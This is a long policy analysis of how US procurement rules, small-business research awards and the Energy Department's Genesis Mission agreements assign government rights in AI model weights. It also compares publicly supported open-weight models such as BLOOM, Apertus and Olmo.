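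If the Navy had shared the cost of the engine model and held a copy of the weights, these powers would let it give the weights to an allied navy, if export controls allowed it, or to a rival company bidding for the next maintenance contract. The rival would first have to sign a non-disclosure agreement or hold a government contract with equivalent terms, and it could not put the weights into its own commercial products. If it did so anyway, the original developer could seek compensation only from the rival, because the clause releases the government from liability for a disclosure that followed the rules. A developer has reason to worry about this, since a lawsuit cannot make the weights secret again.

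Government-purpose rights normally last five years and then become unlimited. The five years start when the parties sign the contract, modification or option that required the development. If the Navy signs on 1 March 2027 and receives the model on 1 September 2029, the developer has two and a half years of exclusive commercial use left. From March 2032, the Navy could publish its copy of the weights or let a rival sell them.

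Either side can ask for a period other than five years. Under *Part 227*, contracting officers should negotiate a longer one when five years is too short for the company to use the data commercially, and neither side has to pay for a change made before delivery.

A five-year period hurts an AI developer less than it hurts the maker of an aircraft part that may sell for decades. The best language models of 2021 have almost no commercial value now, and the Navy's model will probably have little by 2032. The government may therefore get unlimited rights in the weights when hardly anyone wants to use them. The training code and the cleaned data may hold their value longer, so a developer has more reason to bargain over those.

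### Claiming the restrictions

A developer can lose these protections through paperwork errors. Before the award, it must list the software and data it wants to deliver with restrictions, and it must then mark each delivery with the correct legend. For weights on a drive, the legend would go on the drive's container or the covering document.

If the company forgets the legend, the department presumes that it has unlimited rights. The company normally has six months to ask for a correction, and it must show that the omission was inadvertent and the restriction justified. Officers should refuse the correction if unrestricted copies have already left the government. A company that omits the legend could therefore lose control over weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

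Officials can also challenge a restriction, usually for up to six years after final payment or delivery, whichever is later. They need reasonable grounds for doubting the restriction, and wanting wider rights is not enough. If the company does not respond, the contracting officer can find the restriction unjustified, but for commercial products DoD bars officers from doing so solely because the company did not respond. The company can appeal, and the government must normally respect the restriction in the meantime.

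### Commercial software

Most AI companies can avoid the scheme by selling the government a product they also sell to other customers. Software that is used outside government, or was developed for such use, counts as commercial if the company has sold it or offered it to the public. It can also qualify if it will go on sale in time for delivery, or needs only minor modification to meet the government's requirements.

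For such software, DoD tells officers to accept the licence the public gets, unless it conflicts with federal procurement law or fails to meet users' needs. Officers may ask the vendor for wider rights but may not require them.

If weights count as software, a chatbot model on general sale would clearly qualify. The Navy's adapted version might too. A modification is minor if it does not significantly alter the software's non-government function, or if sellers customarily offer that type of change. AI companies often fine-tune models for business customers, so a developer could argue that adapting one for ship maintenance is ordinary commercial work.

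A product's commercial status may even matter more than whether the government helped pay to develop it. The ordinary defence clause governs technical data about any part of a commercial product that the government paid for, but it does not apply to commercial software. If the Navy helped pay for an improved version of a model already on general sale, it could get more rights to the weights as technical data than as software. This is an odd result for a system that bases rights on who paid, and it gives AI companies a good reason to call their weights software.

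Civilian agencies now have less standard wording to rely on because the FAR rewrite removed 52.227-19, the clause that set minimum government rights in commercial software. Koses warns that, without the deleted clauses, contracting officers may have to settle some matters contract by contract. A busy officer who accepts the vendor's form without reading it might agree to a licence that forbids retraining or lets the vendor withdraw the model at will. GSA has also drafted an AI clause that would change some of these terms.

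### Small-business research awards

Congress reserves some federal research money for small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) programmes. The data rules for these awards depart from the principle that rights follow payment, in the developer's favour.

Suppose a ten-person company trains a sonar-analysis model entirely with money from a Navy SBIR contract signed in 2027. The Navy would get unlimited rights under an ordinary contract, but under the SBIR rules it gets restricted rights in software and limited rights in technical data until 2047. A few kinds of material, such as installation instructions, are exempt from these limits. After 2047, the Navy gets government-purpose rights, which never become unlimited.

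The protection also covers later contracts that extend or complete the SBIR work with other government money, although data from each contract have their own 20-year period. The Navy cannot require wider rights as a condition of the award. It may negotiate for them only after the award, and the company can refuse.

Twenty years is effectively the whole life of an AI model. A small firm could take public money for all its development costs and still stop the government from giving the weights to a competitor. The policy may be sensible, since small firms have little else to sell, but it means that the government sometimes gets fewer rights when it pays the full cost than when it pays half.

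### Delivery and deferred ordering

None of these licences by itself gives the government a copy. An older version of the FAR, *Subpart 27.4- Rights in Data and Copyrights*, warned officials that a data-rights clause sets each side's rights but does not specify what the contractor must deliver. The contract has to list the deliverables separately.

If the Navy's contract required only monthly reports and access through the company's servers, the Navy would have to ask for the weights later, probably at a high price and perhaps after its relationship with the company had worsened.

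DoD policy makes this more likely, because it directs officers to acquire only the data, software and rights that the agency needs. It also directs them to list each item with a delivery date and, where practicable, have the bidder price it separately. That is reasonable for engine manuals, since the department would otherwise pay for manuals it doesn't need. But with a new AI system, an agency may not know until much later whether it needs the weights, the training code or the test results.

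Deferred ordering partly solves this problem. If an officer thinks the agency may need more data but cannot yet say which, the contract should include a deferred-ordering clause. The agency can then order technical data or software generated under the contract until three years after it accepts the other deliverables or the contract ends, whichever is later. If the Navy accepted the engine system in September 2029 and the contract ended at the same time, it could still order the weights in August 2032.

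"Generated" means first created in performing the contract, so the Navy could not use the clause to order the company's original $500 million model. Even ordering everything the contract produced might not get the Navy a useful model. Companies often adapt a large model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with the original, and the Navy could not run the system with the adapter alone. If the company had retrained the whole model instead, the Navy could argue that the complete set of weights was new, but the company would reply that almost everything in it came from private work.

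Civilian agencies have a similar clause, Additional Data Requirements, which the FAR rewrite kept unchanged. This clause is broader in that it covers data "specifically used" in the contract as well as data first produced under it. The agency pays for converting and delivering what it orders, and the contractor can still withhold privately developed material that the general clause protects.

Deferred delivery is a separate arrangement for items the contract already names but the agency does not want yet. Under *Deferred Delivery of Technical Data or Computer Software* (Federal Acquisition Regulations System, 1988), the agency has two years after acceptance or termination to call for them. The defence text in force since February 2026 provides only for deferred ordering.

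Contractors pay close attention to these clauses. When the Defense Department proposed revising its technical-data rules, NDIA urged it to remove the draft definitions from the deferred-ordering clause. The definition of a word such as "generated" determines how much a company might have to hand over years after a project ends. An agency that wants a model is safest naming the weights as a deliverable at the start, along with the original model and any code needed to run them.

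### Would stronger rights drive developers away?

The procurement rules already address some of the investors' fears. Apart from some standard exceptions, defence procurement officers may not require a bidder to give up its rights in privately developed software to win a contract. But they may consider how a bidder's restrictions on the software would affect the government when they compare bids, so a company that offers more generous terms may have an advantage. The deterrence argument therefore matters most for proposals that go beyond the present rules, such as claiming wide rights in a private model after a small public contribution.

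C4IP supports the argument with figures on patents. It writes that fewer than 5% of federally held patents had licensees before the Bayh-Dole Act, and that since 1996 licensing under the Act has added $1 trillion to GDP, supported 6.5 million jobs and helped to launch more than 19,000 start-ups. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Measuring the Impact of American Innovation* (2026), launched that September, puts the economic activity in the trillions, using nearly three decades of surveys by AUTM, the association of university licensing professionals. Palmer (2026), in *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds*, reported similar results the next day. The engineer Eric Fossum (2026), in *I helped invent the smartphone camera*, credits the Act with helping to bring the camera chip out of the laboratory.

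These figures show that much commercial activity has followed from funded research, but they have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of it would have happened under different terms. The 5% figure is also a poor guide to data rights because it describes patents that the government owned. Under the standard procurement clauses, the contractor keeps ownership and the government takes a licence.

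The success of the Bayh-Dole system can also support the other side. Throughout the period that C4IP and the Coalition praise, the government held a free licence and march-in rights in the funded inventions, and investors still put money into them. This record hardly supports the claim that the mere existence of government rights deters investment. Investors may have assumed that agencies would not use those rights, in which case a credible threat to use them could still deter investment.

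Evidence on data clauses themselves is thinner. PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Reviews Technical Data Rights Paperwork* summarises a 2026 government notice that estimates the burden on defence contractors at 703,325 hours a year, shared among 46,534 respondents. That is about 15 hours each, which would not deter a large company, though firms with disputed restrictions probably spend much longer. The number of respondents shows that many firms tolerate the terms, but it would not include firms that never bid because of them.

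Leading AI companies' willingness to work with the government now does not show how they would react if every contract gave it broad rights in their models. OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos, and the Department of Energy has memorandums with AI companies. But a memorandum need not involve handing over any weights, and a company with good lawyers can negotiate its own terms or sell a commercial licence.

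C4IP's reasoning also fits some AI developers better than others. It mainly concerns early university discoveries that need years of private investment before anyone can sell them. C4IP says that many recipients of federal funds already struggle to find licensees, and that any added risk would make this harder. It warns that state-backed Chinese firms could then develop the abandoned ideas, but gives no example. A university team with a promising training method is in roughly the position C4IP describes. The team needs public money, so it will probably accept the government's terms, but a later investor may offer less for its company.

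A frontier developer does not have that problem, because private investors already pay for its models. It also has little reason to accept unfavourable terms, since a $20 million contract is small compared with the value of its weights. Such terms are therefore most likely to deter a developer when the government has contributed least and wants the most valuable model. A developer's threat to walk away is much weaker if public money paid for most of the work and it had few other backers.

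C4IP wants Congress to pass the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which it says would ensure that AI inventions can receive patents. Wider eligibility would bring more federally funded AI methods under the government's free licence and march-in rights, so investors may also have to accept this side effect of their own proposals.

An agency that wants more than the standard licence can offer to pay for it. Under defence rules, agencies already ask bidders to price data and software separately, and the parties can agree on special licences. In the Navy's case, the company might refuse to include the weights for $20 million but agree to do so for $60 million if the Navy were barred from sharing them with the company's rivals. If the company refused at any price, the Navy would at least know before signing that it was buying access to the model and not a copy.

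## The view that each agreement should set the rights over the model

People who favour negotiated terms want the government and the developer to agree, before work starts, on who owns the model's weights, who receives a copy, and what each side may do with it. An agency that relies instead on standard clauses, which were drafted for hardware and ordinary software, may learn only in a dispute whether weights count as data, or whether its licence covers the general-purpose model from which the one it paid for was built.

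A start-up and a national laboratory may, for example, want to build a model that predicts how metals crack inside nuclear reactors. The start-up contributes a general-purpose model that it trained with investors' money, the laboratory contributes decades of test results, and the Department of Energy pays for the fine-tuning. A negotiated agreement can give the department wide rights in the fine-tuned weights and only a narrow licence to the start-up's original model. This is hard to do with the standard clauses, because they classify material mainly by who paid for it and when.

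The department tried the negotiated approach in its 2026 agreements for the Genesis Mission. The agreements show that such terms can settle some questions but leave many unclear.

### Why the usual rules do not apply automatically

The Department of Energy makes these agreements under its "other transaction" authority. According to its *Guide to Other Transactions* (2023), most of the legal requirements for contracts and financial assistance do not apply to them, and this flexibility may attract organisations that would not otherwise do work the department funds.

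The Bayh-Dole Act covers only contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, and the data clauses in the procurement rules cover only procurement contracts. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), the template for the Genesis Mission, describes each agreement as a transaction "other than a procurement, grant, cooperative agreement, or loan". The usual rules therefore apply only if the parties write them into the agreement or a law on other transactions requires them.

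Omissions are riskier for the government in an other transaction than in a grant. Federal rules secure a licence to an invention funded by a grant even if nobody discusses it, but an official who forgets to ask for a licence in an other transaction may not get one. The Department of Energy tries to prevent such omissions with a set of model articles, *OT Agreement Articles* (2023). Officials must include the articles marked mandatory, but they can change the wording unless a statute fixes it.

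### The Genesis Mission awards

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy invited applications on 17 March 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). The department's official listing for the $293 million programme, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), sets a maximum award of $16 million.

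*Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the department had selected 278 projects for potential awards by July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. The largest, a nuclear energy project with 32 partners, would receive $60 million over three years, nearly four times the listed maximum. Most projects are far smaller. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes first-phase awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work.

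Companies must also pay at least 20% of the cost of their share of the research and half the cost of demonstration or commercial work. In a defence contract, the government would normally get government-purpose rights from mixed funding of this kind. In the Genesis template, the government's rights in the new model depend on which appendices the parties attach, not on how the costs are split.

The department posted the template in March, revised it on 2 July and listed another revision on 20 July. The terms below come from the 2 July version, and a team may have negotiated different ones. Each agreement combines a payment form, a schedule of work, one of two patent appendices and one of two data appendices. The project's partners then sign a separate agreement among themselves.

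### What counts as the model

The template's broadest term, "AI Artifact", covers data sets, code, prompts, outputs and "models (including architectures, parameters, and weights)" that the partners create, use or improve in the project. Because the definition includes models the partners use, it covers the start-up's original model, even though public money did not fund it.

But the definition alone gives the government no rights, because the government's licences apply to "Data" that the awardee delivers. The term "AI Artifact" matters mostly for the awardee's promise that it has the rights to everything it uses, and for the partners' division of ownership. For dividing ownership, the template has a narrower term, "Project AI Artifact", which covers only what the partners develop during the project. In the reactor example, that means the fine-tuned weights and not the original ones.

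"Data" means recorded information in any form, which easily covers weights. "Model Data" means any data the team generates during the stage of work that creates the model. The template's Data Use Agreement, which a company signs with a national laboratory, is more explicit and defines an AI artifact as data in the form of a model, weights or other material. This improves on the standard clauses because either party will find it hard to argue later that weights are not data.

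### The duty to provide the model through the American Science Cloud

The third stage of work in the template is creating a model. The parties fill in what the model must do and when it is due. The template then requires the awardee to provide it to the scientific community through the American Science Cloud, the government's shared platform for scientific data and AI models. In the public listing for the programme, the department wrote only that successful models "may be integrated" into the cloud. The parties must also describe how they will deploy the model in line with section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, the budget law of July 2025.

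Under the milestone form of the agreement, the department pays for this stage only after it accepts the model, which gives it leverage over delivery that a licence alone would not. Under the reimbursement form, it pays as the awardee spends, so it has less leverage.

The awardee must also sign a certificate confirming that it has reviewed every data set, software library and pre-trained model used to build the new model, that it holds enough rights in all of them to allow deployment on the cloud, and that using the model as agreed will not infringe anyone's patent, copyright or trade secret. It must keep the licensing records for the department to inspect.

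In the milestone form, the awardee certifies its rights only to the best of its knowledge. The certificate in the reimbursement form lacks that qualification, which a small company could easily miss, so an honest mistake could make the certificate false. Few AI developers can trace the rights in every document they trained on. An awardee must also indemnify the government for most liability arising from the project, so if a publisher sued over the reactor model's training text, the start-up might have to pay the government's costs as well as its own.

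The certificate also covers the start-up's original model. If the start-up built that model on another company's open weights, under a licence that restricted some uses, it would have to check whether the licence allowed deployment on a government platform.

The phrase "provided to the scientific community" is less clear. It could mean that scientists send questions to a model running on the cloud, or that they download the weights. The certificate refers to deployment "on" the cloud, which suggests that the government's platform will hold a copy, but the template does not list the weights as a separate deliverable. A company might argue that a link from the cloud to its own servers is enough. Officials who want the weights should therefore add a line to the schedule naming the files and where the awardee must put them.

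The meaning also affects secrecy, because one of the data appendices lets an awardee keep its weights confidential for years. If that conflicts with the duty to provide the model to scientists, the duty prevails, since the template ranks the schedule of work above the data appendix. Giving scientists access through a hosted model would fulfill the duty while keeping the weights confidential. If the start-up agreed to downloads without confidentiality terms, the department could remove the protective markings from its own copy.

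### The two patent appendices

The Bayh-Dole Act does not apply automatically, but the department has written most of the Act's patent terms into its agreements. One patent appendix closely follows the standard clause for grants, and the other is a simplified version. Both let the awardee keep title to its inventions and give the government the usual free licence and march-in rights.

Both also expressly extend the government's licence to the use of an invention within the American Science Cloud, and to the development and "dissemination" of AI models for science and engineering. If the start-up patented its fine-tuning method, the department could have another company use the method to build models for scientists on the cloud, and the start-up could not claim that this went beyond government use.

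The manufacturing rule in both appendices is stricter than the Act's, which requires only an exclusive licensee to promise to make products substantially in the United States. The appendices require this of the awardee and everyone who later receives rights in the invention, unless the department accepts that it is not commercially feasible. If the rule is breached, the department can demand title to every invention made under the agreement, without compensation. Neither the Act nor the template defines what it means to manufacture a model, but the template requires all work under the agreement to take place in the United States unless the department grants a waiver. The start-up would therefore need a waiver to do the fine-tuning in a foreign data centre.

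The simplified appendix is easier on awardees in some respects. They need to report only inventions that the inventor has described in enough detail for a patent attorney to draft an application. They must report these before requesting the related payment, or within the usual two months for inventions that come later. An awardee that forgets to claim title also gets at least 30 days to correct the mistake.

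But the simplified version leaves out two protections. Under the standard version, an awardee usually keeps a free licence to its own invention when the government takes title. The simplified version has no such term, so a company that lost title might need permission to keep using its own method. The standard version also bars a lead awardee from demanding rights in its partners' inventions as a condition of joining the project. Under the simplified version, a small partner would have to negotiate for that protection itself.

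### The two data appendices

The data appendices matter more for the weights. The appendix labelled Open gives the government unlimited rights in everything the awardee delivers, while the one labelled Proprietary lets the awardee restrict what the government discloses. The table also includes the deployment options in the Data Use Agreement.

| Terms chosen | What the government may do with material it holds | When it gets wider rights |
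|---|---|---|
| Open appendix | Use, change, publish or share it for any purpose | On delivery |
| Proprietary appendix: data and models produced in the project | Use it, and share it with government contractors | When the agreed protection period ends |
| Proprietary appendix: confidential data developed privately beforehand | Use it inside the government, and share it with support contractors, or with laboratories and non-profit researchers for evaluation | No date set |
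| Data Use Agreement: the company deploys the model | Use and change it, and share it with support contractors and laboratory operators under non-disclosure agreements | Two years after the project ends |
| Data Use Agreement: the laboratory deploys the model | Copy, change and distribute it to deploy the model in the United States | At once |

Under the Open appendix, the department could publish the delivered weights of the reactor model or give them to the start-up's competitor. The start-up may claim copyright without asking permission, but this gives it little control because the government's licence includes the right to distribute copies to the public. The government's licence for copyrighted software in civilian contracts does not include that right.

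The Proprietary appendix leaves the length of protection blank. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), which governs Genesis work at a physics laboratory near Chicago, has a matching clause that allows up to five years unless the department authorises otherwise. The period starts when the team first produces the data. If the start-up finished the weights on 1 March 2027 and got the full five years, the government would have unlimited rights in its copy from March 2032. Under defence contracts, the five years start at signing, so a developer that spent two years on a model would keep it confidential for longer under the Genesis terms.

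During that time the government can use the weights for any of its own work. The restriction is on disclosure to people "outside the Government or its contractors", and the notice does not specify which contractors. Many AI companies hold federal contracts, so a developer worried about rivals would want to limit sharing to contractors who need the weights for a named task and have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

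The department may also end the protection early by removing the markings if the weights become public, or if the awardee shares them without confidentiality terms or breaks the rules on foreign access.

### Pre-existing models

The Proprietary appendix is weakest at protecting the start-up's original model, the asset the start-up most wants to protect. It lets a company restrict confidential data that it developed privately, but it excludes computer software from that category. It puts restricted computer software in a second category but provides no notice for marking it. The government gets unlimited rights in any data delivered without the right notice. If a court decided that the original weights were software, the department could argue that it may publish them.

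The start-up could reasonably reply that the main agreement defines privately developed data without excluding software, and that this agreement takes precedence over the appendices. But a company should not rest the value of its main product on that argument. It would do better to name the original model in the agreement and state which licence applies to it.

The appendix also contains a drafting error. It gives the government unlimited rights in delivered data that lack "the Protected Rights Notice listed in (b)(1)", but paragraph (b)(1) contains the limited rights notice. Fermilab's clause corrects this by referring to both notices but, like the appendix, has no notice for restricted software.

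### Foreign customers

The Proprietary appendix also gives the department some control over who else may have the model. For two years after the project ends, the awardee needs written approval before giving non-public project data, or rights in that data, to an entity with foreign ownership, interest or control. Read literally, this rule would cover an American reactor builder with a Canadian shareholder. For entities tied to a "foreign country of concern", such as China or Russia, the restriction has no end date.

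Both rules make an exception for a free licence to the general public. The start-up could therefore publish the weights for anyone in the world to download, but it would need approval to sell them privately to a Canadian utility. This makes sense if the aim is to stop one foreign company from gaining an exclusive advantage at American expense, but much less sense if the aim is to keep a dangerous model out of foreign hands.

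The appendix does not make clear whether a foreign customer who only sends questions to the model has "access" to non-public data. Most AI companies sell this service, so the start-up would need an answer before signing. The Open appendix has no such restriction.

### Agreements with a national laboratory

When a company works with a national laboratory, the two sign a Bridge Agreement, under which neither pays the other. The laboratory's inventions and data fall under its own contract with the department, and the company's fall under its other transaction agreement. A model they train together may therefore be subject to two sets of terms, one of them based on the ordinary procurement rules. The company also gets an option to negotiate an exclusive licence to use the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field.

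For projects that keep some material confidential, the partners add the Data Use Agreement, which deals most directly with who owns the model. Each partner owns what it develops alone, and they share ownership of what they develop together. For a fine-tuned model, they choose among three arrangements:

- The partner that did the fine-tuning owns the weights, subject to the licence on the original model.
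- Both partners own the weights jointly.
- The laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the company owns the weights for the specific task. Each licenses its part to the other for the project and for government purposes.

The third arrangement would be awkward if the partners fell out. The reactor model needs both its architecture and its weights to run, and the partners' licences to each other do not cover ordinary commercial sales. The start-up could therefore own the weights and still need the laboratory's permission to sell a product that used them. Joint ownership avoids that division, but the partners would still have to agree on who could license the model to others.

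None of the three covers improvements that a partner makes with its own money after the project. The template has no clause requiring the start-up to deliver next year's version or the laboratory to hand over its own improvements. The government may change the copy it holds, but an agency that wants updates has to ask for them in the agreement.

Continued use of the original model is a more serious problem. Under the Data Use Agreement, the start-up licenses the model only for the project, can revoke that licence, and need not allow use afterwards without a separate agreement. If the partners trained only an adapter, the laboratory could have lasting rights in the adapter but no right to run the model it depends on. The start-up's certificate partly addresses this problem, because the start-up must attest that it can permit deployment on the American Science Cloud, but the certificate sets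 no duration. If the department wants to run the reactor model for ten years, it needs a ten-year licence to the original.

The rights also depend on the deployment option. If the company deploys the model, the department and the laboratory agree not to distribute its non-public parts outside the government for two years after the project ends, except to contractors under non-disclosure agreements. The Data Use Agreement sets a protection period of five years but makes an exception for these deployment terms. If the start-up finished the weights in March 2027 and the project ended that December, the start-up might expect secrecy until March 2032, while the department could claim a right to distribute the weights from December 2029. The start-up could reply that the Proprietary appendix still protects it, but the template is unclear on this point.

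If the laboratory deploys the model instead, the company keeps a licence to use and change it but may not distribute it, except to its own support contractors. This limit has no end date, whereas the government's restraint under the other option lasts two years. The choice therefore matters to a company that hopes to sell copies of the model.

### The open version

For open research, the partners sign a different Bridge Agreement and no Data Use Agreement. The Department of Energy's first template, in March, listed only one kind of Bridge Agreement, and the July version has two. Under the open one, the partners and the government all get unlimited rights in everything the project generates. The partners also agree to claim copyright in the model, including its weights, and to publish it under an open-source licence once it is final.

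This is a clear commitment to openness, with two weaknesses. The partners must agree on the licence, so either could delay publication by rejecting every proposal. If copyright does not protect weights, the partners might also be unable to enforce the licence's conditions against others who download the model, though their promise to publish would still bind them.

Negotiated terms can also cover matters that the standard clauses do not mention. The department's most detailed release precautions are in the Data Use Agreement, which covers models that the partners may keep confidential. If a model could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, the partners must test it for dangerous uses before they release it. They may restrict access to high-risk models or decline to publish them. Partners in an open project intend to publish their models, but they do not sign the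 Data Use Agreement, and the open Bridge Agreement has no equivalent safety review.

### Bargaining power

Negotiation favours the party that can more easily refuse a deal. Wagner, who advises government contractors, warns that other transactions are flexible enough for the department to claim broad rights in new intellectual property, and that potential awardees should weigh the terms carefully. A university group that needs $600,000 to keep its researchers employed has little power to refuse. Its team also has only 30 days after the award starts to sign the agreement that divides the results among the partners.

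A small company may do worse than it would under the standard rules. A small-business research award from the Defense Department would let it stop the government from sharing its software for 20 years, while the Proprietary terms at Fermilab would normally give it five years at most. If it later disputed a finding that it had broken the agreement, its appeal would go to a senior procurement official in the same department.

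When the government wants something from a leading AI company, the company has the stronger bargaining position. It has other customers and better-paid lawyers, and an official under pressure to announce a partnership might settle for access through the company's servers instead of a copy of the weights. Standard clauses protect the government here because the official can truthfully tell the company that the rules don't allow other terms.

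A public template reduces the problem for both sides. Applicants could read the March version before the 1 May deadline, and the department provides editable copies for negotiation. Officials start from a text that already includes a patent licence and a duty to provide the model. The template only partly protects applicants, because the department changed it twice in July, after they had committed their time. Still, a small team is better off proposing edits to a published text than answering a draft it has never seen.

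The template shows that an agency can write terms for weights, but the programme offers little evidence about whether frontier developers would accept them. Most of the awardees are universities and laboratories that already depend on public money. Companies lead only about 7% of the selected projects, and the department expects the companies in a project to receive no more than about 20% of its budget combined.

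### Consistency and disclosure

Another objection is that the terms will differ from one agreement to the next. Even with its wording unchanged, the template allows eight combinations of payment form, patent appendix and data appendix, and the Data Use Agreement adds three ownership options and two deployment options. An agency that wanted to combine models from ten projects might have to read ten sets of terms to find out which weights it could copy.

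The terms also vary by acquisition route and by date. A Genesis Mission official told ExecutiveGov that the programme uses three routes, which are partnership intermediaries, consortia under other transactions, and older kinds of laboratory agreement. The laboratories' own contracts also include Genesis terms, and a modification posted by Brookhaven National Laboratory (2026) revised its version in August. If a single department needs this many documents, the terms would probably differ even more between agencies that negotiate separately.

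New drafting also introduces new mistakes. Besides the confused notices in the data appendix, the simplified patent appendix links one ground for march-in to a promise in paragraph (i), which covers non-profit awardees, although the manufacturing promise is in paragraph (g). A court could probably work out what the drafters meant, but a company facing march-in would have an argument it would not have had under the standard clause, which lawyers have used for decades.

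The best reply is that agencies could share definitions and a short menu of options, and negotiate only the choices that depend on the project, such as how long secrecy lasts or the licence to an older model. Agreements could also cover whole institutions. The Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026) includes a proposal to explore "institutional-level agreements" with universities covering computing, data and AI models. A university would then settle its basic terms once rather than for every grant.

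Secrecy is harder to fix because the public template leaves blank what the model must do, how the parties will deploy it and how long the weights stay protected. These most important facts appear only in the signed agreement. Even the department may not see everything, because an awardee can redact commercially sensitive parts of the agreement among the partners if the department does not need them to check compliance. An outsider could file a Freedom of Information Act request, but the agency might black out the commercial terms. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* names companies such as xAI, but the names do not show whether the government holds a company's weights or may share them.

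For every award, the department could publish which appendices the parties chose, when the protection period ends, and whether a copy of the weights is on a government machine. Companies have good reasons to keep prices and technical plans confidential, but those reasons do not apply to these facts, which a competitor could not use.

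## The view that the public should get open weights or a financial share

A government licence mostly benefits the government. Under the federal-purpose licence, an agency and its contractors may use a funded model, but a town council or a small software company gets nothing unless an agency acts on its behalf. Some people therefore want developers to publish the weights in return for public money, so that anyone can use them. Others want the state to receive part of the income or shares in the company.

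### The case for publication

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and one person's use doesn't leave less for anyone else. Once the public has paid to train a model, keeping the weights secret excludes people who could have used them without adding to the training cost. Publishing the weights also avoids many of the legal problems with the government's other rights, because an agency that can download a model doesn't need to prove that the weights are data or list them as a deliverable.

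Critics of the Bayh-Dole Act have long made this argument about patents. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) describes a 2018 article in *Issues in Science and Technology* that theorised that exclusive licences on funded biomedical research keep other scientists from using basic knowledge, and recommended rewarding universities for making their discoveries freely available. The argument may be even stronger for AI models, because other researchers can retrain published weights for their own fields at a small fraction of the original cost.

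Reflection AI, which supplies models to the national laboratories, told Axios that "you can't do scientific discovery on a closed model". That is too strong, since Los Alamos runs OpenAI's o3, a closed model, on its own machine for plutonium research. A laboratory needs a copy it can keep and control, but that copy doesn't have to be public. The better argument for publishing the weights is that they would help people outside the laboratory. A graduate student could check a published result by running the same model, for example, or a start-up could build on it.

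### Genesis-Science-1

The most ambitious American attempt to give the public open weights is the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the Department of Energy opened in the summer of 2026 to produce models for science. The department calls the planned models a "shared public asset" (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). The first, Genesis-Science-1, is a language model with about a trillion parameters that Arcee is building on the next generation of its Trinity models.

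Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) sets out who does what. Arcee finds the computing power, selects the training data, trains the model and prepares it for release. It has not named the machines it will use. Scientists at the national laboratories define the research tasks, design tests and check the results. They may also contribute experimental data, research software and the logs of supercomputer simulations, once the department has reviewed the material for release.

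As described, the state mainly contributes data and expertise. If Arcee pays for the training itself, the procurement rules would treat most of the weights as privately developed and give the government few rights. The promise to publish is therefore worth more to the public than the standard clauses.

A government can afford to train such a model. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Arcee spent about $20 million, including salaries, on its entire 2025 line-up, which included a 400-billion-parameter model. Genesis-Science-1 will probably cost more because it is larger, but $20 million is a third of what the department set aside for its biggest Genesis project.

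Neither Arcee nor the department named a licence when they announced the model. Arcee released its earlier Trinity models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use, and may well do so again, though the terms attached to outside data could complicate that. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) invites universities and companies to supply data on terms they propose, which reviewers check before accepting the data. If a university offered its chemistry data for non-commercial research only, Arcee might have to leave the data out or restrict the finished model.

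Arcee promised to publish the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations before the end of 2026. The model was still under development in August, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models*, and by early December there was no sign of a release. Until Arcee publishes the weights, outsiders have no right to them. If Arcee decided not to release them, whether the Energy Department could make it do so would depend on the agreement the two signed, because a promise in a press release is hard to enforce in court.

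### Open models that already exist

Other publicly supported projects have already published their weights. The table compares their terms with those of Genesis-Science-1.

| Model | Public support | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Time on a French public supercomputer, worth about €3 million | Responsible AI License: free use, including commercial use, except for a list of banned purposes |
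| Apertus (2025) | Staff of two Swiss federal universities and time on the national supercomputer | Apache 2.0 |
| Olmo (first released in 2024) | $75 million from the National Science Foundation, announced in 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Genesis-Science-1 (planned) | Data, research tasks and testing from US national laboratories | Not announced |

BLOOM is now mainly of historical interest. The AI company Hugging Face coordinated the project, in which more than a thousand researchers trained the 176-billion-parameter model in about four months on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. Its licence bans uses such as giving medical advice, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same bans on the next user. The team hoped to combine openness with some control, but once thousands of people have copies, nobody can see what most of them are doing, so the bans depend largely on users' goodwill.

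ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed Apertus. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of Anthropic's 10^26 ceiling. The Swiss team also published its training code and the means to rebuild its data set, so other researchers can study how the model was made.

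The Apertus team must handle requests to remove personal data. It cannot alter copies of the model that others have downloaded, so it publishes a filter for the model's outputs and advises users to download a new version of the filter every six months. A company that ran the model only on its own servers could apply the filter for every user.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the weights, data and code for its Olmo models. The chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million to the federal award, so public money pays for only part of the programme. Ai2 was still releasing its work on these terms in late November 2026, when it published research tools and models over a week.

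### What a government licence adds to published weights

A government licence adds little once a model's weights are public under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone run the model, change it and sell products based on it. The developer cannot withdraw that permission from users who keep to the terms. The federal-purpose licence covers only federal purposes, so if the NSF holds one in some of Ai2's work, it would have little reason to use it.

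A government may still need a separate licence when the public terms are restrictive. BLOOM's licence bans using the model in law enforcement and immigration decisions, for instance to predict whether someone will commit fraud. A French ministry that screened asylum claims with BLOOM would break the licence, even though the model was trained on a French public computer. The state could have reserved a separate right to such uses when it lent the computer.

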